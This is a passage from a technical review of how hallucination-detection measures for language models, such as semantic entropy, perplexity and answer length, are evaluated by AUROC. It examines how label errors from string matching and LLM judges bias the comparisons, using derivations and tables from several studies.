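Some of the gap may come from the implementation. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, although Farquhar and colleagues had advised that about five is plenty. They also used a different language model to group the answers, and weighted each sample by the probability of its whole text, apparently without adjusting for length. In a long answer, small differences in token probabilities multiply, so one sample can receive almost all the weight. The entropy is then close to 0 even if the samples disagree.

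On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55, at or barely above chance. This might be because the models wrote out their reasoning step by step, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had asked for one brief sentence. Long solutions are also harder to group by meaning, because two of them can reach the same result by different steps.

The lowest AUROCs may be too high. Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score by applying a rule to the test answers, and no AUROC in their main results is below 0.50. A measure with a reported AUROC of 0.51 could therefore have ranked answers slightly worse than chance in its intended direction.

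Because of these differences, *OpenHalDet* does not overturn the 2024 results for short factual answers, but it shows that semantic entropy's lead depends on the task, the methods it is compared with, and implementation details.

### A small audit and the role of chance

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each had about 3 billion parameters, was compressed to save memory, and answered 200 TriviaQA questions. Their word-overlap baseline measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with five other samples. SelfCheckGPT uses a second language model to check whether the samples contradict the answer. Token margin is based on the model's token probabilities. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

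| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 [0.746, 0.908] | 0.873 [0.767, 0.965] |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 [0.543, 0.883] | 0.856 [0.720, 0.960] |
| Token margin | 0.718 [0.573, 0.838] | 0.887 [0.815, 0.946] |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 [0.499, 0.859] | 0.892 [0.798, 0.964] |

Word overlap scored well above semantic entropy on Llama and slightly below it on Qwen. Mittal and Mittal conclude that word overlap, which takes little compute, is statistically indistinguishable from the more elaborate methods, and that the ranking of the four measures reverses between the two models.

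The intervals are wide because Llama got only 12 of 200 questions right and Qwen only 5. Llama's answers form 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but the pairs are not independent because each right answer appears in 188 of them. Llama's AUROC is an average of only 12 numbers, one for each right answer, and each number is the share of wrong answers with a higher uncertainty score than that right answer.

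The standard error of an average of n numbers is about their standard deviation divided by √n. If the 12 shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√12, or about 0.09, and a 95% interval extends about 0.17 to either side of the average. This is close to the interval for semantic entropy on Llama. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many right answers, or about 800 questions at the same accuracy. For Qwen, moving one right answer from the most certain end of the ranking to the most uncertain would lower the AUROC by 0.20.

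Mittal and Mittal calculated their intervals with a bootstrap. They resampled the answers at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, recalculated the AUROC each time, and kept the middle 95% of the results. The intervals for Qwen are mostly narrower than those for Llama, even though Qwen had fewer right answers. One reason is that AUROCs close to 1 have less room to vary. Another is that the bootstrap can only reuse Qwen's five right answers and can't show how different a sixth might have been, so the Qwen intervals are probably too narrow.

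The reversed ranking is also weak evidence. Mittal and Mittal report a rank correlation of −0.80 between the two models, but if the order of the four measures were random, a correlation at least that negative would occur one time in six. On Qwen, all four AUROCs lie within 0.04 of each other, and a single answer can change an AUROC by far more than that.

Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two measures are equally good. Both measures scored the same answers, so an unusual set of questions may raise or lower both AUROCs together. A better test would bootstrap the difference between the two AUROCs. The audit is a reason to include word overlap as a baseline, but it is too small to show which measure is better.

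The low accuracy may also mean that some of the labels are wrong. Under exact matching, the much older OPT model with 30 billion parameters got 39% of TriviaQA right, compared with 6% for Llama here. The automatic marker may have rejected correct answers because they were full sentences. If so, it may have favoured word overlap, which also depends on how an answer is phrased.

Chance is a much smaller problem for the *Nature* study. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the same reasoning gives a standard error of about 0.03 for one model on one dataset, and averaging over 30 combinations reduces it further. Farquhar and colleagues gave no standard errors for their averages, arguing that consistency across datasets was more informative. Semantic entropy's lead of 0.09 is too large for the random choice of questions to explain.

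### A direct test on one mix of questions

The benchmark results are strong evidence that semantic entropy is useful as a filter, because selective answering tests how well a measure catches errors. Semantic entropy did well on this test across six models and five subjects, without any labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues calculated each AUROC within a single dataset, so differences between subjects such as arithmetic and biology could not inflate it.

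The researchers only observed that high entropy and wrong answers tend to occur together. They did not change the information a model had and measure whether its entropy changed in response. Entropy and errors might both rise because some questions are harder than others. Semantic entropy also misses any error that a model repeats in every sample, however high the average AUROC is.

The correlation also depends on the questions the researchers chose. They gave five public datasets equal weight and left out the supporting passages so that the models would make more mistakes. A company's help desk receives different questions and may give the model documents that answer them. A threshold that refuses 20% of trivia questions might refuse 5% or 50% of the help desk's questions, and the accuracy gained could be larger or smaller. Before relying on the filter, the company would need to label the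 model's answers to a sample of its own questions and measure rejection accuracy on them.

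## How marking errors change AUROC

So far we have assumed that every correctness label is right, but automatic markers make mistakes. How much these mistakes distort AUROC depends less on how many there are than on whether they are related to the uncertainty score.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a new blood marker against an uncertain diagnosis, which they call an imperfect reference standard. Machine learning researchers study it as learning from corrupted labels. Both fields start by recognizing that the groups labelled "right" and "wrong" each contain a mixture of right and wrong answers.

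### Errors unrelated to the score

One TriviaQA question asks what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are types of. The reference answer is "(Wild) at", evidently a garbled "wild cat". *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports it among the questions on which LLM judges disagreed most. A marker that relies on this reference may reject a correct answer, whether the model was sure of it or not.

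Marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score if the marker misjudges truly right answers at the same rate at every level of uncertainty, and does the same for truly wrong answers. The two error rates may differ from each other.

Let a be the share of answers labelled right that are right, b the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong, and A the true AUROC. The observed AUROC comes from pairs of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. There are four kinds of pair:

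| The answer labelled right is | The answer labelled wrong is | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled wrong has the higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | ab | A |
| wrong | right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |
| right | right | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |

In the second row the labels are the wrong way round, so a pair that the score orders correctly counts against it. In the last two rows both answers come from the same group, and either is equally likely to have the higher score. (Ties count half throughout.) Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

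observed AUROC = 1/2 + (a + b − 1)(A − 1/2).

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the same relation in different notation. Marking errors multiply the distance between the AUROC and 0.5 by a + b − 1. This factor is 1 when the labels are perfect. If a + b = 1, the labels carry no information about correctness, and every measure has an AUROC of 0.5.

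If half of the answers are right and the marker flips a random share p of the labels, then a and b both equal 1 − p. The formula becomes A(1 − 2p) + p, the version that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) simulates a test with an AUROC of 0.977 on 100 healthy and 100 sick patients, then changes 5% of the diagnoses at random. The AUROC falls to 0.940 (95% confidence interval 0.910 to 0.971), which is consistent with the formula's prediction of 0.93.

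### The same marker and a better model

Marking errors have a fairly small effect on AUROC when the model is right half of the time. For example, if a measure has a true AUROC of 0.85 and the marker flips 5% of labels, the observed AUROC is about 0.82.

Now suppose that the model is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the marker labels 45 of the 900 right answers as wrong and 5 of the 100 wrong answers as right. Of the 140 answers labelled wrong, only 95 are wrong, so b is 0.68. Of the 860 labelled right, 855 are right, so a is 0.99. The factor a + b − 1 drops to 0.67, and the observed AUROC is about 0.74.

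| Model accuracy | a | b | Observed AUROC if the true value is 0.85 | Observed AUROC of a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The same marker's errors therefore lower the measured AUROC more for a better model. Someone who tested the measure on a series of improving models would see its AUROC fall and might conclude that it stops working on strong models, even if its true AUROC stayed the same. The formula for equal groups often understates this effect, because high accuracies are not unusual in these tests. In the question-answering experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, models got between 54% and 96% of questions right.

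With imperfect labels, AUROC also depends on the proportions of right and wrong answers, because a and b change with those proportions. This weakens the earlier argument that AUROC is independent of them. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same effect for recall and specificity, which normally don't depend on how common each class is.

The effect on AUROC also depends on the kind of marking error. Suppose again that the model is right 90% of the time and the true AUROC is 0.85. A strict marker that rejects 10% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one lowers the observed AUROC to 0.68. A lenient marker that accepts 10% of wrong answers but never rejects a right one leaves it at almost 0.85. If the model is usually wrong, the strict marker lowers the AUROC less than the lenient one does.

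Two models with equal accuracy may still get labels of different quality. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a judge whose verdicts on biology answers were much more informative for one model than for another. Marking errors would then shrink AUROC by different amounts for the two models.

### Biased values, preserved order

When marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty measure, the derivation shows that the expected value of AUROC moves from its true value towards 0.5. AUROC is therefore biased in the statistical sense. Santilli and colleagues describe this shift in their appendix, but their main text calls AUROC in this case "noisy but unbiased".

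Santilli and colleagues mean that the errors don't favour any measure. Every measure tested on the same answers has the same a and b, so the formula shrinks all their AUROCs by the same factor. This preserves their order only if a + b exceeds 1. If a + b is below 1, the labels are more misleading than informative, and the order reverses.

Menon and colleagues call AUROC "immune" to label corruption, by which they mean that the score that maximises AUROC on corrupted labels also maximises it on clean ones. A classifier trained on corrupted labels doesn't automatically have this guarantee, because training usually minimises a smooth substitute for ranking errors. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the guarantee still holds if the substitute is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for ranking a pair one way and the other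 way by the same margin add up to a constant, whatever the margin. Many common substitutes, including the logistic loss, are not symmetric.

Unrelated marking errors therefore shrink the expected gap between two measures but don't change which one is expected to score higher. If a + b − 1 is 0.67, a true lead of 0.09 shrinks to 0.06, which is harder to tell from chance. In a small test, the errors may still reverse the order if they happen to fall on answers that one measure ranks well and the other badly.

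### Errors related to the score

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. An uncertainty score based only on length gives every long answer a high value and every short answer a low one. Its true AUROC is 0.50, because length is unrelated to correctness here.

The marker handles short answers perfectly but rejects half of the right answers among the long ones, perhaps because the extra words reduce the overlap with the reference. The labels then look like this:

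| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled right | 50 | 25 |
| Labelled wrong | 50 | 75 |

These labels form 75 × 125 = 9,375 pairs. In 75 × 50 = 3,750 of them, the answer labelled wrong is long and the one labelled right is short, so the score appears to order them correctly. In 50 × 25 = 1,250 pairs the lengths are reversed, and the remaining 4,375 are ties, which each count as half. The observed AUROC is (3,750 + 2,187.5)/9,375, or about 0.63.

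If the marker had spread the same 25 mistakes evenly over the right answers, the observed AUROC would have stayed at 0.50. Marking errors unrelated to the score can only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, but these errors made a useless score appear to detect wrong answers.

Marking errors can also reverse which of two measures has the higher AUROC. For example, a second measure that ignores length might have a true AUROC of 0.65. The marker's errors are unrelated to this measure, so the first formula applies, with a = 1 and b = 100/125 = 0.8. Its observed AUROC is 0.62, slightly below the length-only score's observed AUROC.

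According to the general rule given by Santilli and colleagues, the observed AUROC is too high if the marker tends to reject right answers with high uncertainty or accept wrong answers with low uncertainty. It is too low if the marker's errors run in the opposite direction. In the example above, a score that gave long answers low uncertainty would get an AUROC of 0.37.

Length is the only link for which Santilli and colleagues found evidence in existing benchmarks, but they suggest that rare words might be another, since unusual wording can make an answer both less probable to the model and less similar to the reference. They also warn against using the same language model to judge answers and to compute the uncertainty score, because its mistakes could then affect both. A classifier trained on one marker's labels carries a similar risk, because it can learn the marker's mistakes along with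 the model's.

Badly written questions may also have this effect. Ielanskyi and colleagues cite a TriviaQA question asking who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year". The reference answer is Justin Trudeau, but Jean Chrétien also took office in a November. Because the question doesn't give the year, a model may vary its answer, which raises its semantic entropy, and the marker will reject any answer that fits a different year.

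In medicine, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an imperfect reference standard can make a scan look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tend to err on the same patients. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with those of the reference and the other's were not. The example with length has the same structure, because only one of the two measures shares the marker's weakness.

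### How much a few errors can do

A researcher who knows only the number of marking errors can still bound how much they change the AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares the average and worst cases for e errors among N answers, half of them correct. If the errors fall at random, the AUROC moves by about (e/N) × |2A − 1|, where A is the true AUROC, which matches the shrinkage formula. If they fall on the answers where they change the AUROC most, it can move by up to about 2e/N, whatever the value of A.

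If four of 400 answers are mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.85 drops by 0.007 on average and by as much as 0.02 in the worst case. The worst-case change doubles when comparing two measures, because one mislabelled answer can raise the AUROC of a measure that gives it very high uncertainty and lower that of a measure that gives it very low uncertainty. Four errors could therefore create or erase a lead of 0.04, which is as large as many that papers report.

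These bounds assume groups of equal size, and a single error can change the AUROC more when one group is small. Suppose that 20 of 200 answers are wrong and a measure separates them perfectly from the rest. If the marker labels the most confident right answer as wrong, the AUROC falls from 1.00 to 20/21, or about 0.95. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the same mistake would lower it by only 0.01.

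The worst case is relevant even though no marker deliberately chooses the most damaging answers. A marker that shares a bias with the measure concentrates its errors at one end of the ranking, where they do the most harm. In the example with short and long answers, 25 errors among 200 answers moved the AUROC by 0.13, compared with a worst-case limit of 0.25. Random errors would have moved it by zero on average, because the true AUROC was 0.50.

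### Several markers, and correcting the result

Using several markers can reduce marking errors. If three markers each flip 5% of labels independently, their majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. For the model with 90% accuracy, this raises the observed AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83, close to the true value of 0.85.

The judges' labels have to be averaged before the AUROC is calculated. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead compute a separate AUROC from each judge's labels and take the mean. This makes the result more stable. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04 in some of their tests, and using four judges roughly halved it. But each separate AUROC is too close to 0.5, so their mean is too. Three independent markers, each with a 5% error rate, would still give an average AUROC of 0.74.

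Neither method removes a mistake that all the markers make. If every marker rejects the same 25 long answers, the vote reproduces the same labels and the AUROC stays at 0.63. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) models this by treating an average of several labels as a distorted version of the true probability plus random noise. Averaging more labels shrinks the noise in proportion to one over the square root of their number but doesn't reduce the distortion. The garbled reference "(Wild) at" can also cause a shared mistake, even if it is unrelated to the uncertainty score, because every marker that relies on it is liable to make the same error.

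Agreement between markers is weak evidence that they are right. McHugh and colleagues note that repeating a diagnosis exposes random variation, but that doctors who rely on the same flawed information can agree and all be wrong.

If the errors are unrelated to the score, a researcher can also correct the AUROC by solving the formula for its true value:

A = 1/2 + (observed AUROC − 1/2)/(a + b − 1).

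This correction requires a and b, which people can estimate by re-marking a sample from each labelled group. It also makes the AUROC estimate less precise. Suppose they re-mark 100 of the answers labelled wrong and find that 68 are actually wrong. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.59 to 0.77. If a is known to be 0.994, an observed AUROC of 0.735 corresponds to a true value between 0.81 and 0.90. This range does not include sampling error in the observed AUROC.

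Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, develop a more efficient correction for medical tests, which recovers the whole curve. It still requires that a and b are known and that the errors are unrelated to the score. They cite an earlier proof that if either condition fails, the scores and labels alone don't determine the true score distributions.

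When marking errors are related to the uncertainty score, the correction can move AUROC further from its true value. In the example with short and long answers, a is 1 and b is 0.8, so the formula turns the observed 0.63 into 0.67, when the true value is 0.50. To prevent this, the people who re-mark the answers have to measure how often the marker is wrong and also check whether its mistakes become more or less common as the uncertainty score rises.

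## Automatic marking compared with human marking

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers published between 2020 and March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology. Only six used human labels to mark answers. They counted the other 61 (91%) as using automatic marking, though these apparently include seven papers whose marker they could not identify. Only 14 of the 61 (23%) checked their marker against human marking.

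Comparing automatic marks with human marks is the only way to find out whether a real automatic marker's errors are related to the uncertainty score, and several recent studies have done this.

### Right answers that string matching rejects

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the clearest counts. In that study, three people marked each of 200 answers that the open model Mistral 7B gave to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The sample was chosen to include many disagreements between two automatic markers, ROUGE-L with the common threshold of 0.3 and the LLM judge GPT-4o-mini.

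| Marker | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision is the share of rejected answers that people also marked as wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the marker rejected. With 200 answers, only one set of counts fits the reported figures. People marked 70 answers as wrong, and each marker caught 67 of them. But ROUGE also rejected 100 of the 130 right answers, while the judge rejected 24. Neither error rate applies to ordinary answers because of how the researchers chose the sample. The paper's discussion at one point describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing errors, which is the reverse of what its table shows.

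The fado example showed why ROUGE gives full-sentence answers such low scores. More generally, if a one-word reference appears in an answer of n words, the score is 2/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.3 rejects every such answer longer than five words.

The marking method has a large effect on measured accuracy. Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, but the models often ignored this instruction. With five short example answers added to the prompt, the two figures moved closer together, to 20.9% and 35.8%.

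Santilli and colleagues compared seven automatic markers, along with eight uncertainty measures, on four models and four question datasets. They also collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers from one model, Qwen2.5 7B. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. A prompted LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed most with the human judgements. A version of ROUGE-L had the next-highest agreement. It requires the whole reference to appear in the answer and ignores everything else, so it doesn't penalise length, but a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers.

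The other string and embedding markers did worse, and some did not agree with people at all because of a badly chosen threshold. The best threshold also varied between datasets. Ilia and Aziz found the same sensitivity to the threshold in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, where ROUGE-L was a mediocre marker at 0.3 and a good one at 0.1.

### Answer length as an uncertainty measure

*The Illusion of Progress* includes answer length as a baseline. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open with no examples in the prompt. EigenScore and eRank are calculated from the model's internal state. EigenScore depends on how much that state varies between sampled answers, and eRank depends on how many dimensions it effectively uses within one answer.

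| Measure | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with LLM judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-adjusted entropy over wordings | 0.718 | 0.645 |

With ROUGE labels, an answer's word count had a higher AUROC than any of the uncertainty measures. On Mistral, EigenScore and eRank had correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with answer length, so much of their apparent success probably came from tracking length.

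The paper's headline result is that perplexity's performance drops by 45.9%. This figure is the fall in AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the smaller number. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because chance is an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. Perplexity's margin over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

The 0.852 for perplexity on Mistral may also come from reversing the score. No AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.50, even for measures that barely work, which suggests that the researchers used whichever direction of each score worked better. Perplexity on Mistral tended to be lower for longer answers, so a marker that rejects long answers would tend to mark low-perplexity answers wrong. If the researchers did reverse the score, its AUROC would be 0.148 in the intended direction, with high perplexity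 predicting error.

With no examples in the prompt, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC under the judge for both models on all three datasets, but under ROUGE it beat the other proper measures in only one of those six cases. It was also one of the steadier measures when the judge replaced ROUGE. Its average AUROC over the datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 on Llama 3.1 8B. Length-adjusted entropy over wordings fell slightly less on Mistral but changed more on Llama.

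Semantic entropy beat perplexity on TriviaQA in *The Illusion of Progress*, with an AUROC of 0.832 to 0.789, but lost to it in *OpenHalDet*. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and took their labels from GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of judge can't explain the disagreement. A more likely cause is a difference in how the two teams computed semantic entropy.

Santilli and colleagues found the same length bias across a wider range of markers. Their length baselines were competitive with proper measures under string and embedding markers but ranked last under LLM judges. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers changed rank the most. Santilli and colleagues suggest that sequence probability's link with length explains why it ranked high in an earlier benchmark that used ROUGE-L.

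The two studies differ on whether answer length is a useful uncertainty measure when the marking is accurate. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers were longer even by the judge's labels. When the prompt included examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 under the judge, close to semantic entropy (0.732) and well above perplexity (0.635). The prompts may account for the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief, complete sentence, which makes lengths more uniform. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers as brief as possible, and a model given that instruction may write at length mainly when it has no short answer to give. Refusals, which the judge marked wrong, also tend to be long, but Mistral refused too rarely for them to be the main reason its wrong answers were longer.

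If length has a much higher AUROC under one marker than under another, as with 0.934 and 0.634 here, that is a warning sign of a bad marker. A high AUROC for length alone does not prove that the marker is bad.

### Choosing a marker to flatter a measure

If the ranking depends on the marker, a researcher can improve a measure's position by choosing the marker. To test how much, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 measures on several combinations of models and question datasets. They counted how often each measure came in the top three, first using AUROCs averaged over many LLM judges, and then using whichever marker suited that measure best.

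| Measure | In the top three, averaged over judges | In the top three, most favourable marker |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-adjusted | 56% | 67% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |

Perplexity could thus look like a leading measure in nearly half of the tests or in one in eight, depending on how the answers are marked. A researcher who tries several markers and thresholds and keeps whichever gives the most sensible-looking results may favour the new measure without noticing. Part of the gain would appear even if the markers differed only by chance, because the best of many noisy results usually overstates the true value.

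Some automatic markers also don't work for this purpose. BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares runs of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the commonly used implementation returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two, so an answer such as "Paris" scores zero even when it matches the reference exactly.

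They address this by averaging over several judges, as described earlier. They varied the judge's model (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3), the prompt and the temperature, because even one judge with one prompt can give a different verdict when run again. Using more than about ten judges added little. All the judgements together cost roughly $40, so expense is a poor reason to rely on a single judge.

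Averaging also leaves the researcher less room for choice, provided they fix the panel before seeing the scores. The first column of the table still relies only on LLM judges, which may share errors, so it shows how much a measure's position can vary but not which position is correct.

Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore was among the automatic markers that agreed most closely with human markers, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked uncertainty measures differently from every other marker. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the smaller version of AlignScore with its default settings, and suggest that some adjustment might make its ranking agree with the others.

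### Rankings based on human labels

Santilli and colleagues used their human labels to assess the automatic markers, but ranked uncertainty measures using automatic labels. Ilia and Aziz calculated AUROCs from human labels. They had four models answer 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA (100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous), giving twelve settings of 100 answers. One of the two researchers marked each answer.

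They then compared seven uncertainty measures under human and automatic labels. They called a marker good if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.7 against the human labels, and bad if it was below 0.3. The good markers included LLM judges and, in some settings, string or embedding markers with a suitable threshold.

Even good automatic markers lower the AUROC of the best uncertainty measures. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, and this fell by 0.11 on average with good automatic markers. Semantic entropy, which ranked fourth with 0.76, fell by only 0.03. Ilia and Aziz conclude that marking errors distort the evaluation of informative measures most.

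Random errors would produce much of this pattern, because they shrink every lead over 0.5 by the same proportion. Averages over the twelve settings fit this well:

| Place under human labels | Average AUROC | Average change under good markers | Share of lead over 0.5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.775 | −0.038 | 14% |
| Fourth | 0.674 | −0.026 | 15% |
| Last | 0.578 | −0.003 | 4% |

The first and fourth measures lose almost the same share. The last measure seems to lose less, but its lead is so small that a 14% loss would be only 0.01, too little to distinguish from no change. On average, good markers mostly shrink the differences between measures, which makes a real lead harder to detect but does not favour any measure.

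Bad markers gave the measure that was truly first an average rank of 4.4 out of seven, and the one that was truly last an average rank of 4.1. A random ordering would average 4.0 for both. These averages slightly exaggerate how much bad markers distort the ranking, because a measure in first place can only fall and one in last place can only rise.

The clearest sign of related errors is an AUROC that moves away from 0.5, which random errors can't cause on average. Entropy over exact wordings had an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the lowest of the seven measures, but it averaged 0.96 under bad markers. One plausible reason is that exact matching accepts mainly short answers, which a model is also more likely to repeat word for word. Short answers would then tend to both be marked correct and have low entropy. Another possibility is that these markers accepted so few answers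 that the AUROC became very unstable.

Individual settings are hard to interpret because each has only 100 answers. If 70 of them are right, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.05. For Qwen2.5 7B on the ambiguous questions, the first measure had an AUROC of 0.68 and the fourth had 0.65, so the human ranking is largely due to chance. The changes in AUROC between markers are more reliable than the AUROCs themselves, because both markers labelled the same answers.

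With that caution, semantic entropy looks weaker against the human labels than it does in *The Illusion of Progress*. It came first in none of the twelve settings, while verbalised confidence, P(True) and semantic confidence (the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the answer under test) each came first in three. *The Illusion of Progress* tested none of these three measures, so semantic entropy led there against weaker competition.

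### Checking a judge

The studies agree that LLM judges are usually closer to human marking than string matching is. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a judge where possible, after checking it against human marking on any new task. Ilia and Aziz argue that the usual check is not enough, because in their data markers with F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9 still produced noticeably different rankings of the uncertainty measures.

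An F1 score reflects how many errors a marker makes, but not whether those errors occur on answers with high or low uncertainty. Two markers with the same F1 score can therefore distort an AUROC in opposite directions.

Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing the judge on the task it will perform. A researcher has people mark a sample of answers, then compares each measure's AUROC under the human labels with its AUROC under the judge's. If every measure loses about the same share of its lead over 0.5, the judge's errors are probably unrelated to the scores. If one measure gains while another loses, the judge's errors favour the first. The result applies only to those measures, models and questions, so a judge that passed in an earlier paper still needs a new check.

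Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 marked answers are enough to tell good markers from bad ones. Confirming that one uncertainty measure beats another by 0.02 AUROC would take many more. Small samples are mainly useful for ruling out bad markers, such as ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, which rejected three quarters of the correct answers in the Mistral sample.

### Clinicians as markers

In most of these studies, people compared an answer with a reference and needed no knowledge of the subject. In medicine, a correct answer may differ from the reference in ways that only a specialist can assess. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health*, used 1,670 questions from the membership examination of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, excluding those that needed images or tables or didn't suit short answers. GPT-4o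 answered each question ten times.

On the full set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 and perplexity had 0.62. Certified obstetricians and gynaecologists then judged the answers to 105 of the questions. With their labels, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.00) and perplexity had 0.57 (0.405 to 0.68), which is consistent with chance.

Random marking errors can't explain both changes, so the results don't show that semantic entropy is almost perfect and that poor labels had hidden this. To lower semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.97 to 0.76, random errors would have to remove about 45% of its lead over chance. Perplexity's 0.62 would then correspond to a true value of about 0.72, but its AUROC with the clinicians' labels was below 0.68. Either the errors in the full set were related to one of the measures, or the 105 questions were different from the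 rest, perhaps easier to separate. A fair test would compare both kinds of label on the same 105 answers.

The study supports the claim that semantic entropy beats perplexity here, since semantic entropy led under both sets of labels and the intervals don't overlap. The reason for its lead is less clear, because the step that groups answers by meaning succeeded for only 30% of the questions, although the score remained informative when grouping was incomplete. For many questions, variation in wording may have contributed as much as variation in meaning.

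### Judges that resemble the measure

An LLM judge can also share a weakness with the measure it helps evaluate. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), GPT-3.5 grouped long answers by meaning to calculate semantic entropy, and GPT-4 or GPT-4o marked them. These models belong to the same family, and both tasks consist mainly of comparing the meanings of two answers.

A question from *The Illusion of Progress* shows how this could inflate an AUROC. It asks for one element that a topographic map shows. The reference answer is "Relief", and a model answered "Elevation", which is equivalent in context. Suppose both GPT models treat these words as different in meaning. If the sampled answers use both words, the grouping step wrongly splits them and semantic entropy rises. The judge also wrongly rejects "Elevation", so semantic entropy appears to have correctly flagged a wrong answer.

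Santilli and colleagues expect this effect to be limited because good judges make few errors. That is reasonable when the differences between measures are large, but a few badly placed errors can create a lead of a few hundredths in AUROC. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style might affect both a judge and a verbalised confidence score. If a model hedges when it reports low confidence, and the judge is more likely to mark hedged answers wrong, the confidence score will look better than it is.

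The study used Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, and all 450 answers that people marked came from Qwen2.5 7B. The study therefore showed good agreement between the judge and people only for answers from the judge's own model family. Agreement might differ for the Falcon and Mistral models in the study.

None of these studies measured how much a shared model or style changes an AUROC. A study could do so by keeping the answers and scores fixed, marking the answers with judges from several model families, and comparing each result with the one from human labels. Ilia and Aziz have most of what this comparison needs, since Llama 3.1 8B was both a judge and one of the models under test, but their main results average it with other good markers.

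### Where people disagree

Human labels are the best standard available, but human markers also disagree. Three people marked the 200 answers in *The Illusion of Progress*, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80. Ilia and Aziz had a second person mark the answers in two of their settings, and kappa was 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on the ambiguous questions. If each marker accepts half of the answers, a kappa of 0.75 means they disagree on about one answer in eight.

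Some disagreement comes from questions that have several defensible answers. More detailed instructions can reduce it, but they also define what counts as right. Ilia and Aziz accepted a response that contained a correct reference answer, without requiring the marker to verify its other claims, so a response with the right name and a false date could count as right. Santilli and colleagues told their markers to reject answers with contradictory details and to rely on the text provided, not their own knowledge.

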